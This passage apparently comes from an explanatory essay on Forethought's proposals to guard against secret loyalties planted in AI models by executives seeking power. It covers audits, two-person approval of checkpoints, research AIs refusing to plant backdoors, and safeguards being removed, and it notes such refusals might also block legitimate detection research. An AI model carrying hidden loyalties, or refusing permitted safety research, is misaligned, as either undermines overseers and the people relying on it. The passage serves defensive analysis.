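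Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the training code, as Forethought proposes. To do this properly, they would need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets, and every auditor with that access would be another target for spies. They would also need AI tools about as good as the developer's own. Audits at the time of purchase may come too late, since an executive could have corrupted the developer's internal models long before. Regular audits inside the company would catch more, but they would slow the company's work and might meet resistance if rivals didn't face them too.

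Forethought also wants security rules that bind senior executives, who can often demand exceptions that an engineer would not get. The drone manufacturer could require two people from different departments to approve any change to a checkpoint, even one the chief executive ordered. AI systems that do research could refuse to plant secret loyalties or bypass security, whoever asked. Such limits would sometimes hold up legitimate work. An AI that refused to help plant secret loyalties might also refuse to help researchers who plant them in test models to learn how to detect them.

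A chief executive may be able to dismiss the people who enforce these rules, and a head of state may be able to replace the regulators. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It argues that the safeguards are still worth having, because one person can't remove all of them alone, and because leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity.

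Safeguards may also disappear for more ordinary reasons. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to publish fixes faster, and an intruder got through that same month. An executive who wanted to remove a safeguard could give a similar excuse. The drone manufacturer could make this harder by having its system automatically notify the force and an outside auditor whenever anyone suspended a rule. The drones could also reject any model signed during the suspension until both had approved it.
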